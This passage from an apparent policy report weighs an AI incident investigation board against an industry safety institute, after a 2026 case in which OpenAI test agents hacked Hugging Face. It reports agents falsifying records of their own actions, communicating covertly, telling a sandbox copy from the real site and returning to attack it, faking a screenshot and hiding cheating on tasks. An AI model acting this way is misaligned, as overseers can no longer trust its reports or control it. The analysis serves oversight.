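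In November the task force changed how it encourages companies to report, advising federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months for those that voluntarily disclose critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. The FAA offers pilots a similar bargain, but pilots report to NASA, which can't punish them. Developers would report to the government itself, under a temporary policy that each agency would have to carry out. Limiting regulators' penalties also may not protect developers from private lawsuits. Hoefer points out that a candid report, which might describe what engineers knew and when, could be as useful to a plaintiff as to another developer's safety team.

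California could eventually accept federal reports in place of its own. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal standards that are at least as strict as the state's (Wilson Sonsini, *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers*, 2025). This would save companies from reporting twice, but it would not give anyone the job of investigating.

### Testers, members and invited guests

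The US and UK governments both have institutes with the technical skill to examine frontier models, but their main work is testing. NIST (2026) says its Center for AI Standards and Innovation facilitates testing and collaborative research. The UK's AI Security Institute has published a report on unsanctioned behavior by agents during cyber testing. Testing can uncover incidents, and GovAI lists government evaluators among those who have revealed recent ones. But an institute that finds an incident in its own test is in a very different position from an investigator who arrives at a company after something has gone wrong.

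The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, concentrates on sharing information. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, describes an agreement among the members to tell one another about flaws in their models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. An escaped agent fits these categories awkwardly. In the Hugging Face hack, the model was the attacker rather than the target, although its ability to hack would presumably belong in the third category. The institute also found it unclear how the members use the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether a warning like the one from Davis-Besse would reach the other members.

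Developers also publish incidents voluntarily. In September OpenAI announced a framework for reporting misalignment, its term for models acting against their developers' intentions, and reported six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Anthropic has published a long report on break-ins by its own agents.

METR is the closest AI has to an outside accident investigator, and it has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents as well. Agreements like these give it no right to enter other companies. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

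## Would either model work for AI?

An investigation board for AI looks workable, provided the law gives its staff access to companies and requires developers to preserve evidence. An operators' institute would be harder to build, because AI developers compete for the same customers and nothing obliges them to join.

### Proposals for an AI investigation board

The idea is older than the Hugging Face break-in. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared how health care, transport and cybersecurity deal with incidents. In American health care, states had adopted a list of serious events in different ways, so their figures were hard to combine nationally. In transport, investigators looked for root causes, and their findings led to safety measures. Dixon and Frase wanted a national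 reporting system for AI and an independent board to investigate the most significant cases.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, made a more detailed proposal in September 2026, after the break-in. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and work with outside experts such as METR, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. Their proposal also includes some safeguards for the companies. Investigations would open only on clear triggers and cover only the incident, the law would protect some confidential information, and a single agency would take the lead.

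A lead agency would be useful because so many officials are now asking OpenAI questions. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the individual attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. Most of these officials enforce the law, so OpenAI's lawyers have good reason to treat each question as a step toward a penalty. An AI board would probably also need the rule that keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages.

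GovAI's seven recommendations, also from September, are mainly about what developers must do. Besides wider reporting and independent investigations, GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve and to make it easier to tell which agent did what. It would test a safe harbor that gives some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. Developers would also have to plan how to fix their failures, and someone would check that they had done so. These measures would cover most of the five steps of learning from a failure, but the developer would write the plan for change, whereas the NTSB, as the investigator, writes its own recommendations.

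| Proposal | Access to evidence | What starts an investigation | What developers must keep | What others learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and Frase | Developers must design systems that support investigations | A "significant" incident, still to be defined | Possibly automatic records, like those of a flight recorder | Causes and safety recommendations |
| Arnold and Llerena | Power to compel documents and testimony | "Clear triggers", still to be listed | Records, on the model of the NTSB's rules for wreckage | What happened, except for some confidential information |
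| GovAI | A legal requirement for independent investigation | A sufficiently serious incident or near miss | Data that the law would specify | Lessons, shared across the industry |

Two bills in Congress would create a board covering both cybersecurity and AI. The one from September 2026 includes the subpoena power that the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) lacked. The bipartisan bill from November appeared during a series of technology outages. Covering both subjects would give a board plenty of cases, which the CSRB sometimes didn't have. But cybersecurity specialists may know little about how training shapes a model's behavior.

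### What should start an investigation?

Most of these proposals are vague about what would trigger an investigation. The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident, and people can usually recognize a plane crash, but it is less clear what counts as an AI incident.

Some proposals would not or might not have covered the Hugging Face hack. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) treats frontier AI as a "security-critical" sector, along with nuclear power, aviation and some biological research. But the regime would cover only incidents that occur after a developer deploys a model, and the Hugging Face hack happened during a test.

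The proposed AI Kill Switch Act is more specific. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, developers would have 15 days to tell the Department of Homeland Security about unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. They would also have to report a model that sabotages a lawful shutdown order, hides a capability from monitoring, or escapes control. The hack killed nobody, so whether the bill would cover it probably depends on how officials interpret a loss of control.

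*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm but didn't. There is a good case for including such events in AI. Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences at Hugging Face were limited, but that similar behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

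An AI board could take a short report on each near miss and send a team only when a case involved something new, much as the NTSB's members leave most reports to staff. If the board had to investigate every near miss, it would soon have more cases than it could handle, since a developer may run tens of thousands of agents in one exercise.

The trigger could then depend on what the AI system did, such as getting past its limits or hiding its actions, instead of on who was hurt. The voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 already defines a control incident roughly this way. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using a message board in late May, about six weeks before the main attack. A requirement based on behavior might have covered this incident, which an injury-based requirement would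 have missed.

### Can investigators trust the records?

Unlike an airplane, which can't alter its flight recorder, OpenAI's agents falsified some records of their own actions. An investigator who relies on an agent's account of its work may therefore reach the wrong conclusion even if no one at the company lied.

One remedy is to compare records from different places. An agent that can alter its own company's logs is less likely to be able to alter those of the victim or an internet provider. Developers can also write logs to a system that no agent can reach. GovAI's recommendation on identifying agents would help too, because the OpenAI researchers had trouble tracing messages to their authors.

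The records also have to survive until investigators arrive, and aviation still has trouble with this. In January 2023 an American Airlines jet crossed a runway at New York's Kennedy Airport without clearance, and a Delta jet had to abandon its takeoff. Both cockpit recorders kept only the last two hours of sound and had recorded over the incident. The NTSB recommended recorders that keep at least 25 hours. The three American pilots declined to give recorded interviews, and their union supported them because it thought recording would make witnesses less candid. The NTSB subpoenaed them, according to FLYING's *NTSB Subpoenas American Crew Involved in Near-Collision at JFK*.

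AI developers can lose evidence just as easily while fixing a problem. OpenAI sensibly deleted its agents' messages to stop them from communicating, but an investigator would want the messages copied first. An investigator would also want a copy of the main model, which OpenAI later deactivated.

Rep. Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make a company preserve a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, along with data on its operation. But this duty would begin only when the government ordered the company to restrict or shut down the model, which might be weeks after the important events. The inspection that followed would check whether the company had obeyed the order, and would not have to find out why the model misbehaved.

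Preserved weights would give investigators of AI incidents an advantage over the NTSB, which can't repeat a destroyed airplane's last flight. They could run a copy of a model through the same test hundreds of times, changing one condition at a time. For example, they could remove the impossible exercises and see whether the agents still tried to cheat. The results would be much better evidence about causes than the agents' own explanations.

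But the copy might notice that it was in a reconstruction. In October 2026 the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task, and they began attacking the live website of Epoch AI, a research organization. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how Trajectory redirected the agents to a local copy of the site. The agents twice worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real site. So good behavior in a reconstruction doesn't necessarily show how a model behaved the first time, although investigators learn a lot if it repeats the bad behavior.

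### Investigating the company as well as the model

A board full of AI researchers could be so interested in the model that it neglected the managers. Nguyen and colleagues warn that investigations centered on model behavior "risk building the company's defense for it". If the official account is that a "rogue" agent escaped, the company can present itself as one of the victims. OpenAI gave its agents considerable freedom in how they did their work, and Singh (2026) similarly argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that calling their autonomy the cause obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions in which it used them.

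There is evidence that managers' decisions mattered. In September, *The New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives months before the hack to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the extract in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures.

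These arguments strengthen the case for a board and are good reasons to give it a wide remit. At Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board investigated the budget cuts as well as the operators' mistakes. An AI board with subpoena power could demand the employees' emails and interview the executives who answered them. The researchers from METR and Redwood had no right to do either, and the public learned about the warnings from a newspaper.

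### Who has the expertise?

Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for frontier developers, which can pay far more than a government agency. The NTSB has a similar shortage of experts, and its party system is a reasonable way to deal with it. An AI board could make the developer supply engineers to explain its systems, under the board's control and without a vote on the conclusions. Hugging Face, as the victim, could also take part. It has a strong interest in finding faults that OpenAI might overlook, much as a pilots' union does when a manufacturer blames the crew. Rival developers have the right skills too, but they would learn the developer's valuable secrets.

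Specialists from nonprofits could fill some of the gap. METR would have much less reason to worry about losing future invitations if it worked under contract for a board that didn't need to be invited. The researchers at OpenAI analyzed transcripts with a model that was itself under investigation. Investigators could instead use another developer's model and check a sample by hand, although that model might have some of the same faults.

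AI companies have recently become more open to outside scrutiny, at least in their public statements. Singh reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees, and that OpenAI has backed a proposal in Congress for mandatory independent verification. If the companies keep their promise, evaluators will already know the systems when something goes wrong. But a company can withdraw voluntary access after an embarrassing incident, and investigators would then need a legal right to it.

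### Keeping secrets without hiding lessons

AI companies have legitimate secrets, including how they train their models. A detailed account of how an agent escaped might also help attackers. Dixon and Frase expected that even an automatic recorder would raise concerns about security and proprietary data, and that companies would resist unless lawmakers dealt with those concerns thoroughly.

The best approach is to let investigators see almost everything and let the board decide what to publish. The company would have to persuade the board to keep a passage private, whereas OpenAI had the final say over METR's report. The board could also publish a lesson immediately, such as a warning about shared systems in tests, and withhold the technical details until other companies had fixed the same weakness.

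Removing names, as INPO and NASA do, would work less well for AI. With about a hundred reactors, a reader can't easily tell which one a report describes. But there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so engineers at the other companies could probably guess which one was involved. A confidential system for AI would therefore need to protect the companies and employees who report even if someone identifies them.

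### Plans for an operators' institute

The argument for an operators' institute is that developers already have the knowledge a public board would have to acquire. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) use lessons from voluntary safety schemes in aviation and nuclear power to make recommendations for national regulators and for AI industry bodies, including the Frontier Model Forum. They conclude that voluntary schemes can do important work by using companies' own expertise and resources.

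Aviation and nuclear power support this conclusion, but both industries also have strong regulators. INPO relied on the NRC at Peach Bottom, and pilots report to NASA partly because doing so generally spares them an FAA penalty. An American AI institute would have no comparable federal regulator to rely on, so INPO's success may be weak evidence of how such an institute would do alone.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), describes what an AI industry body might look like. The report is about security, especially protecting models against theft and misuse, but much of the design would suit an institute that learns from incidents. A developer would register its model and assess its own security, and then an outside auditor would check it. A committee would review the result and list certified companies in a public register. Members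 would also have to report incidents and scan regularly for weaknesses. A company that fell short would have to correct the problem, and the industry body could suspend its certificate or announce its failure publicly.

Mitch and colleagues compare the consortium with three alternatives.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
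| Authorization to sell AI to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry consortium | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with some government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments, based partly on seven existing security schemes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The researchers expect a consortium to adopt lenient standards because strict ones would keep companies from joining. The oil industry had this problem with its "lowest common denominator" standards. But companies might take rules more seriously if they had helped write them, and those rules would be more likely to work in practice.

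A government could strengthen a consortium without taking it over, for example by buying AI only from members. A company that left would then lose its federal contracts. The oil spill commission similarly suggested requiring companies to join an institute before they could drill in public waters. But an AI developer with few government customers could still stay out.

Peer evaluation would be harder to copy. Utilities lend INPO their engineers, who take home good ideas from the plants they visit. OpenAI would be unlikely to welcome a Google engineer for two weeks, because the engineer could take its ideas back to Google. An AI institute would probably need its own permanent inspectors, who could share safety lessons between companies and keep everything else confidential. Engineers would then learn less from one another than they do through INPO's visits.

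### Do AI developers share a fate?

In 1979 a utility could close a reactor for repairs without losing its customers to another utility, and state regulators usually let it recover its costs. An AI developer that delays a model for two months may lose business to a rival that doesn't. A developer may even gain customers after another company's accident, if they blame that company for it. OpenAI's executives apparently had a release date in mind when they turned down their employees' request for better monitoring.

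The political consequences of an accident are more widely shared. After the visa applications, the White House demanded immediate disclosure from every developer, although Hoefer reports that Anthropic had told the government about the applications itself. Public opinion may also shift against the technology as a whole, as it did against nuclear power. Dixon and Frase note that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023.

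AI developers share a reason to fear a disaster, but each also has a strong reason to keep up with the others. Few people expect the country to give up AI, and in this respect developers are more like the oil companies than the utilities of 1979.

A law could give AI developers more of a shared fate, as the liability rules do for reactor owners. Suppose Congress required five developers to split equally all claims above $1 billion from an accident at any of them. After an accident with $6 billion in claims, each would owe $1 billion of the excess, including the four that had done nothing wrong. Each developer would therefore have a financial reason to check the others' safety practices. Careful companies would understandably object to paying for careless ones. Charging riskier companies more would partly answer this objection, but someone would first have to assess how risky each company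 is.

### What insurers could do

Insurers created safety institutions in other industries before governments did. Neely notes that nineteenth-century insurers paid for Lloyd's Register to judge which ships were sound, and that fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical products. Decades later, the American workplace safety regulator wrote that private testing into its rules.

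An AI insurer could charge less to a developer that let outsiders inspect its tests, and refuse to cover one that kept no reliable logs. It could make membership in an institute a condition of coverage, as the founders of INPO planned for nuclear power.

But insurers need data on past losses to set prices, and the early fire insurers had many fires to learn from. There have been few serious AI accidents, and a model released this year may fail in different ways from last year's. Near misses could supply some of the missing information, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists estimating insurance risks as one use of incident reports. So insurers would probably need a reporting system before they could do much to enforce one. A large developer might also go without insurance unless the law required it.

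Neely thinks publicity may work sooner. After the attack on Epoch's website, Epoch and Trajectory published their own accounts on the same day, although nobody had required them to. Trajectory admitted, among other failures, that a manager's medical leave had left a gap in supervision. Neely argues that each organization knew the other would publish, but admits that two reports are weak evidence. This pressure also requires an outside victim, because Epoch would have had nothing to publish if the agents had attacked only Trajectory's own computers.

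### Does antitrust law allow it?

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to fix prices or hold back products. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic's chief executive had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

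The lawsuit is about slowing down, which is different from telling a competitor how an agent escaped. Sharing the cause of an incident doesn't raise prices or keep a product off the market, and the Frontier Model Forum's members have already agreed to exchange some safety information. The legal risk grows if an institute asks its members to delay their models until they fix a fault, or if it expels a member and customers then avoid that company. INPO's influence depends on this kind of pressure, so an AI institute would be safest legally if it only shared information about incidents, which is the easier part of INPO's work.

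Congress could make the boundary clearer. An amendment to the annual defense bill by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, printed in the Congressional Record, deals with collaboration over "adversarial threats and AI security risks". It opens by defining the antitrust laws, which suggests that the senators had this problem in mind. A public investigation board would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because each company would give its information to the government and the board would tell the others what they needed to know.

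### Is the NTSB too slow for AI?

An AI model may be obsolete before investigators finish. Tatyana Bolton, a former CISA official, made a similar objection about cybersecurity in 2021, saying that "the timelines alone would make a 'cyber NTSB' almost impossible" (R Street Institute's *Can NTSB-style oversight work for cybersecurity?*).

The NTSB's board members voted on the collision near Washington 363 days after it happened. METR's report came out 44 days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face. According to the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Google released four models in the seven weeks to November 18, 2026, or about one every two weeks. At that pace, a company would release about three more models before an investigation as quick as METR's finished, and about 26 before one as long as the NTSB's did.

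This comparison makes the problem look worse than it is, because models released close together may have much in common. If a developer instead produced a substantially new generation every four months, the NTSB's investigation would last about three generations, while METR's would end just over a third of the way to the next generation.

| Investigation | First urgent recommendations | Full findings |
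|---|---|---|
| NTSB, collision near Washington | 41 days | 363 days |
| CSB, Texas City explosion | About 5 months | 2 years |
| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face hack | None | 44 days, on a narrower set of questions |

METR was faster partly because it examined much less. A fuller investigation of OpenAI would certainly have taken longer than 44 days.

A slow report's usefulness depends on what it finds. A finding about one model's behavior may not apply to its successor, but weak monitoring, impossible exercises and pressure to meet a release date can persist through many models. NTSB reports also contain both kinds of finding, since an airline may retire an aircraft but keep the training program that contributed to the crash.

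The NTSB also warns people without waiting a year, and an AI board could issue urgent recommendations about as quickly for dangers it had already confirmed. It could tell developers to separate agents that shared a system, or to keep a test paused until someone outside the team had checked the repair. It could order them to preserve a model before retiring it. The board would need longer to explain how the behavior had developed in training or determine whether it belonged to a wider pattern.

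Even a recommendation made after 41 days would have come too late for Hugging Face, because most of the attack happened within a week of OpenAI restarting its tests. Only a rule already in force, or someone with the authority to keep the tests paused, could have worked in time.

But an urgent recommendation in late August could have reached other companies in time. METR's report had already described what agents did when they faced impossible exercises. In October, Trajectory still gave its agents an impossible exercise, told them never to give up, and left them with access to the live internet. The agents tried to break into Epoch's database and impersonated its staff by name. Epoch has since proposed that evaluators get consent before a test, monitor it while it runs, and report fully afterward. But no public body is responsible for sending that advice to every company that tests agents,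 or for asking what each one did about it.

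## Can such an institution be created before a disaster?

Such an institution can be created before a disaster, but few clear examples exist. The best is the American committee on recombinant DNA, which scientists asked for before their research had hurt anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team both followed disasters of some kind. American nuclear regulation began before any serious accident at a power plant, but regulators still missed the warnings that preceded Three Mile Island.

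| Body | Had a disaster already happened? | Powers at first | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission, as a safety regulator (1954) | Atomic bombings, but no major accident at a power plant | License reactors and write safety rules | Congress gave the work to the NRC, which opened in 1975 |
| IAEA (1957) | Atomic bombings, but no major accident at a power plant | Promote nuclear energy and inspect what governments let it inspect | Still operating, with wider powers |
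| Recombinant DNA committee (1974) | No | Advise on risks and draft research guidelines | Replaced in 2019 |
| Commercial Aviation Safety Team (1997) | Yes, 13 major fatal accidents in 30 months | Agree on voluntary safety projects | Now part of a larger national team |

### Biologists stop their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met a small group of colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In an open letter published in *Science* on July 26, they asked researchers to stop such work until an international conference had assessed the hazards. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed this moratorium, the first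 voluntary one in the history of science.

The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, to create a committee to assess the risks and develop guidelines, according to a National Academies timeline. NIH created it on October 7, less than 11 weeks later. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and proposed that research continue with safeguards suited to each experiment. NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. The researchers had raised the alarm themselves, though NIH's *About Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* attributes the committee to public concern.

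The committee started quickly because NIH could make the guidelines a condition of its grants without asking Congress for new powers. Stopping was also fairly easy, since few laboratories could do the work and nobody yet had a product to sell. AI developers are in a very different position. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 people at leading AI companies signed a petition that month asking the US government to preserve the option of slowing down. But most of them can't halt their employers' projects the way Berg's colleagues could halt their own.

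The committee did learn, and NIH relaxed the guidelines over the following years as experience suggested that most of the experiments were safe. But Morgan's *Biotech Panel Wrestles With Oversight Role* describes new techniques outpacing the committee's original charter while other agencies moved to regulate the same field. The accident that Berg's group feared didn't happen in those early years, so it is hard to know whether the safeguards prevented it or were unnecessary.

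### The IAEA and its slow growth

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower described the horror of nuclear war to the United Nations and proposed an international agency for the peaceful use of atomic energy. Walker and Wellock write that the first Soviet hydrogen device prompted the speech. The agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957, 12 years after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so its founders had already seen much of what the technology could do.

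At first the IAEA could inspect only what governments agreed to place under its supervision. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 greatly widened its work, but its inspectors still concentrated on sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons program while the agency checked the country's declared sites. In response, the agency's board approved a model agreement for wider access in 1997, 40 years after the agency opened. Each country may accept or decline the agreement.

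The IAEA already existed when the Chernobyl disaster happened in April 1986. Within five months governments had used it to adopt two treaties, one of which requires countries to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. They would have needed much longer if they had first had to found an agency. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar agency for AI. He notes that the international nuclear regime took decades to build and expects an AI version to grow in steps too.

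### From old crashes to new dangers

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) is a poor example of acting before a disaster, because fatal accidents prompted its creation. AeroSafety World (2007) counts 841 deaths in those accidents, which occurred between July 1994 and January 1997. In February 1997 a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 percent in ten years. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies joined CAST voluntarily, and each sent officials senior enough to commit their organization to action.

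At first CAST studied old crashes. Its first team set out the sequence of events in ten well-documented accidents in which crews had flown working airplanes into the ground, and listed 106 possible remedies. Another team then judged which remedies were practical and affordable. In 2000 the GAO's *Aviation Safety* noted that the government's safety initiative was still concentrating on the causes of past accidents and incidents.

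CAST later moved toward studying events that had hurt nobody. A team studying runway collisions began using data on incidents, and in about 2008 the FAA and the industry started pooling such data in a shared system. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes a problem that CAST addressed without waiting for a crash. Pilots were reporting alarms that warned of nearby ground when they thought they were safe, and they were growing used to the alarms. Analysts worked out what set off the false alarms, CAST adopted two remedies, and reports of such alarms fell.

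By 2007 CAST's analysts estimated that its work had cut the risk of fatal accidents by 73 percent. The figure is partly modeled, because they estimated how much each safety project would have reduced the risk of accidents in their historical data. The FAA reports an 83 percent fall in fatality risk from 1998 to 2008, but attributes some of it to new aircraft and regulations.

CAST's projects are voluntary, but FAA inspectors check whether airlines have considered the risks CAST identifies and may watch an airline more closely if it hasn't. CAST still exists as one of several groups within the US Aviation Safety Team, according to Commercial UAV News' *The New Drone Safety Team*. The larger team met in July 2026 at the headquarters of a helicopter industry association (VAI, 2026). CAST strongly supports the case for studying near misses but offers little support for founding an institution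 early.

### The nuclear regulator that came early

In 1954, before the United States had any commercial nuclear plants, Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to protect the public from the hazards of civilian nuclear power. But the commission wasn't independent, because it also made nuclear weapons and promoted nuclear power. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article calling for mandatory outside evaluation of AI companies, is therefore only partly right when it argues that the United States built an independent nuclear regulator without waiting for a reactor to melt down.

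The Atomic Energy Commission often put promoting nuclear power ahead of regulating it. In 1955 one commissioner, Willard Libby, worried that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the new industry before it got started. The following year a group of utilities applied to build an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, and the commission granted a construction permit despite its safety advisers' reservations. Some of that reactor's fuel melted in October 1966. Congress didn't separate regulation from promotion until 1974, so the independent regulator came after a meltdown, although the meltdown did little harm outside the plant.

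By the time of the Davis-Besse near miss in 1977, the NRC had independence, legal powers and a permanent staff. But it was preparing for a large pipe break rather than a stuck valve, even though the Atomic Energy Commission had held 135 days of hearings on emergency cooling systems, which produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

A good record can also lead to complacency. The Kemeny Commission observed in its report that after many years without evidence of harm to the public, the belief that nuclear plants were safe enough "grew into a conviction".

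Early regulators did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, but they had prepared well to limit the damage from one. Walker and Wellock credit the old agency with demanding high standards of design and construction, and the plant's containment building held during the accident.

### Is it better to start now?

The argument for creating an institution before a disaster is that founding one takes years, the first disaster may be too harmful to wait for and learn from, and there are already near misses to study.

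The delay between a disaster and the opening of a new institution varies a lot. INPO started work within nine months of Three Mile Island, while the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) opened 13 years after Bhopal. Suppose an AI board would take three years to set up, and the chance of a serious AI accident is 10 percent a year. If Congress starts now, the chance of an accident before the board opens is 27 percent. If Congress waits for an accident, there will be no board for the first one, and a 27 percent chance of another before the board opens. These numbers are invented, but waiting would also be worse with any similar numbers, unless the disaster makes founding much faster.

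A skeptic can answer that disasters give institutions their money and authority. A board founded without one may get only a few staff and little cooperation from the companies it wants to investigate. The CSB was founded after several disasters and still had no money for seven years, so a board founded before any disaster might do worse.

This objection is serious, but it overestimates how well disasters prompt reform. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026) reports that in November 2026, almost 22 months after the collision near Washington killed 67 people, lawmakers still hadn't settled which safety rules should apply to the military. Governments can also use powers they already have. The recombinant DNA committee relied on NIH's control over grants, and Belfield suggests letting AI companies buy large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. The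 US government already controls exports of such chips, though a president could use those controls for other purposes or drop them.

The premise about how severe disasters could be is harder to test. Aviation can learn from crashes because even a terrible one kills a few hundred people and leaves the industry and its investigators intact. It would be much harder to learn from an AI system that disabled hospitals across a country, or that nobody could shut down. People disagree about how likely such a disaster is. If the premise is right, it supports a regulator or a body that studies near misses rather than a direct copy of the NTSB, because a board that waits for accidents can't prevent the first one.

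As the nuclear example shows, people who design such a body early have to guess which failures matter, and they can guess wrong. Similarly, an AI body designed in early 2026 might well have focused on the wrong models. The newsletter article criticized the AI bills in Congress at the time because virtually all of them were about evaluating models before their public release. METR had just reported on AI agents misbehaving inside the companies that built them. A few months later, an unreleased OpenAI model helped attack Hugging Face.

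A well-written law can reduce this risk by specifying the institution's powers without limiting what it may study. The NTSB's statute doesn't list the causes it may find. The NRC's main difficulty in the 1970s was that nobody searched its incident reports systematically for surprises, and a narrower or broader statute probably wouldn't have changed that. CAST moved from one kind of accident to another as its data changed. An open mandate helps but doesn't remove the risk, because experts hired to study one danger will tend to keep finding it.

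The premise about near misses has the best evidence, and a board created today would already have many to investigate. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents overreached, deceived the people they worked for, or both. One agent made a fake screenshot of a web app to show that it had finished a task. Another accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem and widened its stated margin of error so that its result wouldn't look suspiciously precise. On the hardest tasks, 16 percent of successful runs involved cheating.

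An institution created before a disaster might not have the means to do its job. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a testing requirement constrains companies only to the extent that the responsible agency has the staff and tools to keep up with new models. That agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lost its director in July 2026 after three months. A weak institution may be worse than none if companies can cite its visits as proof of safety and Congress then considers the matter settled.

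The worry about false assurance applies more to bodies that approve products than to ones that investigate failures, because an investigation board never has to certify that a model is safe. The board could also publish a yearly list of serious incidents that it lacked the staff or access to examine, which would make its weakness hard to hide. Companies already reassure the public without any board. False assurance is therefore a good reason not to give a small new body the job of approving models, but a weaker reason not to create an investigation board.

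### Have the incidents of 2026 been enough?

The Hugging Face hack was sudden and alarming, like the focusing events Birkland studied, but it did much less visible harm. Political responses came very quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 6 | Illinois' governor signs SB 315, the state's law on frontier AI |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| July 17 | Bloomberg reports that the White House is considering an independent AI regulator |
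| July 21 | OpenAI admits responsibility, and Senator Mark Warner introduces a bill on testing and incident reporting |
| July 23 | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act |
| July 31 | Advocacy groups ask Congress to investigate |

A coalition of AI policy and safety leaders asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation of an OpenAI security incident, with help from outside auditors, according to MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. "We could not have asked for a clearer warning shot," the coalition wrote. Dozens of other organizations signed Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), which urged Congress to act before a worse disaster forced it to.

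The bills arrived within days partly because people had already been working on them. Senator Warner introduced his on the day OpenAI came forward, so he can't have written it in response. The text from Warner's office (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, but the provision is in a section about testing models before release. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had published in June. Its July version would have required developers to report a loss of control within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt, but would have given the government no subpoena power to investigate what they reported.

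The AI Kill Switch Act was a more direct response. A company that disobeyed an emergency shutdown order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Representative Lieu's office, 2026). The bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. The bill's powers are for emergencies, and none would create a permanent body to learn from failures.

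By December 4, 2026, Congress had three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, including a revised FRONTIER Act, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. The state laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois all predate the news of the hack. In July the House voted 216 to 212 for a defense bill that included an AI incident reporting program for the Pentagon, but Congress had not finished the final version by early December. The White House has acted faster through its task force and voluntary guidance, but a president can undo these measures as easily as the previous ones.

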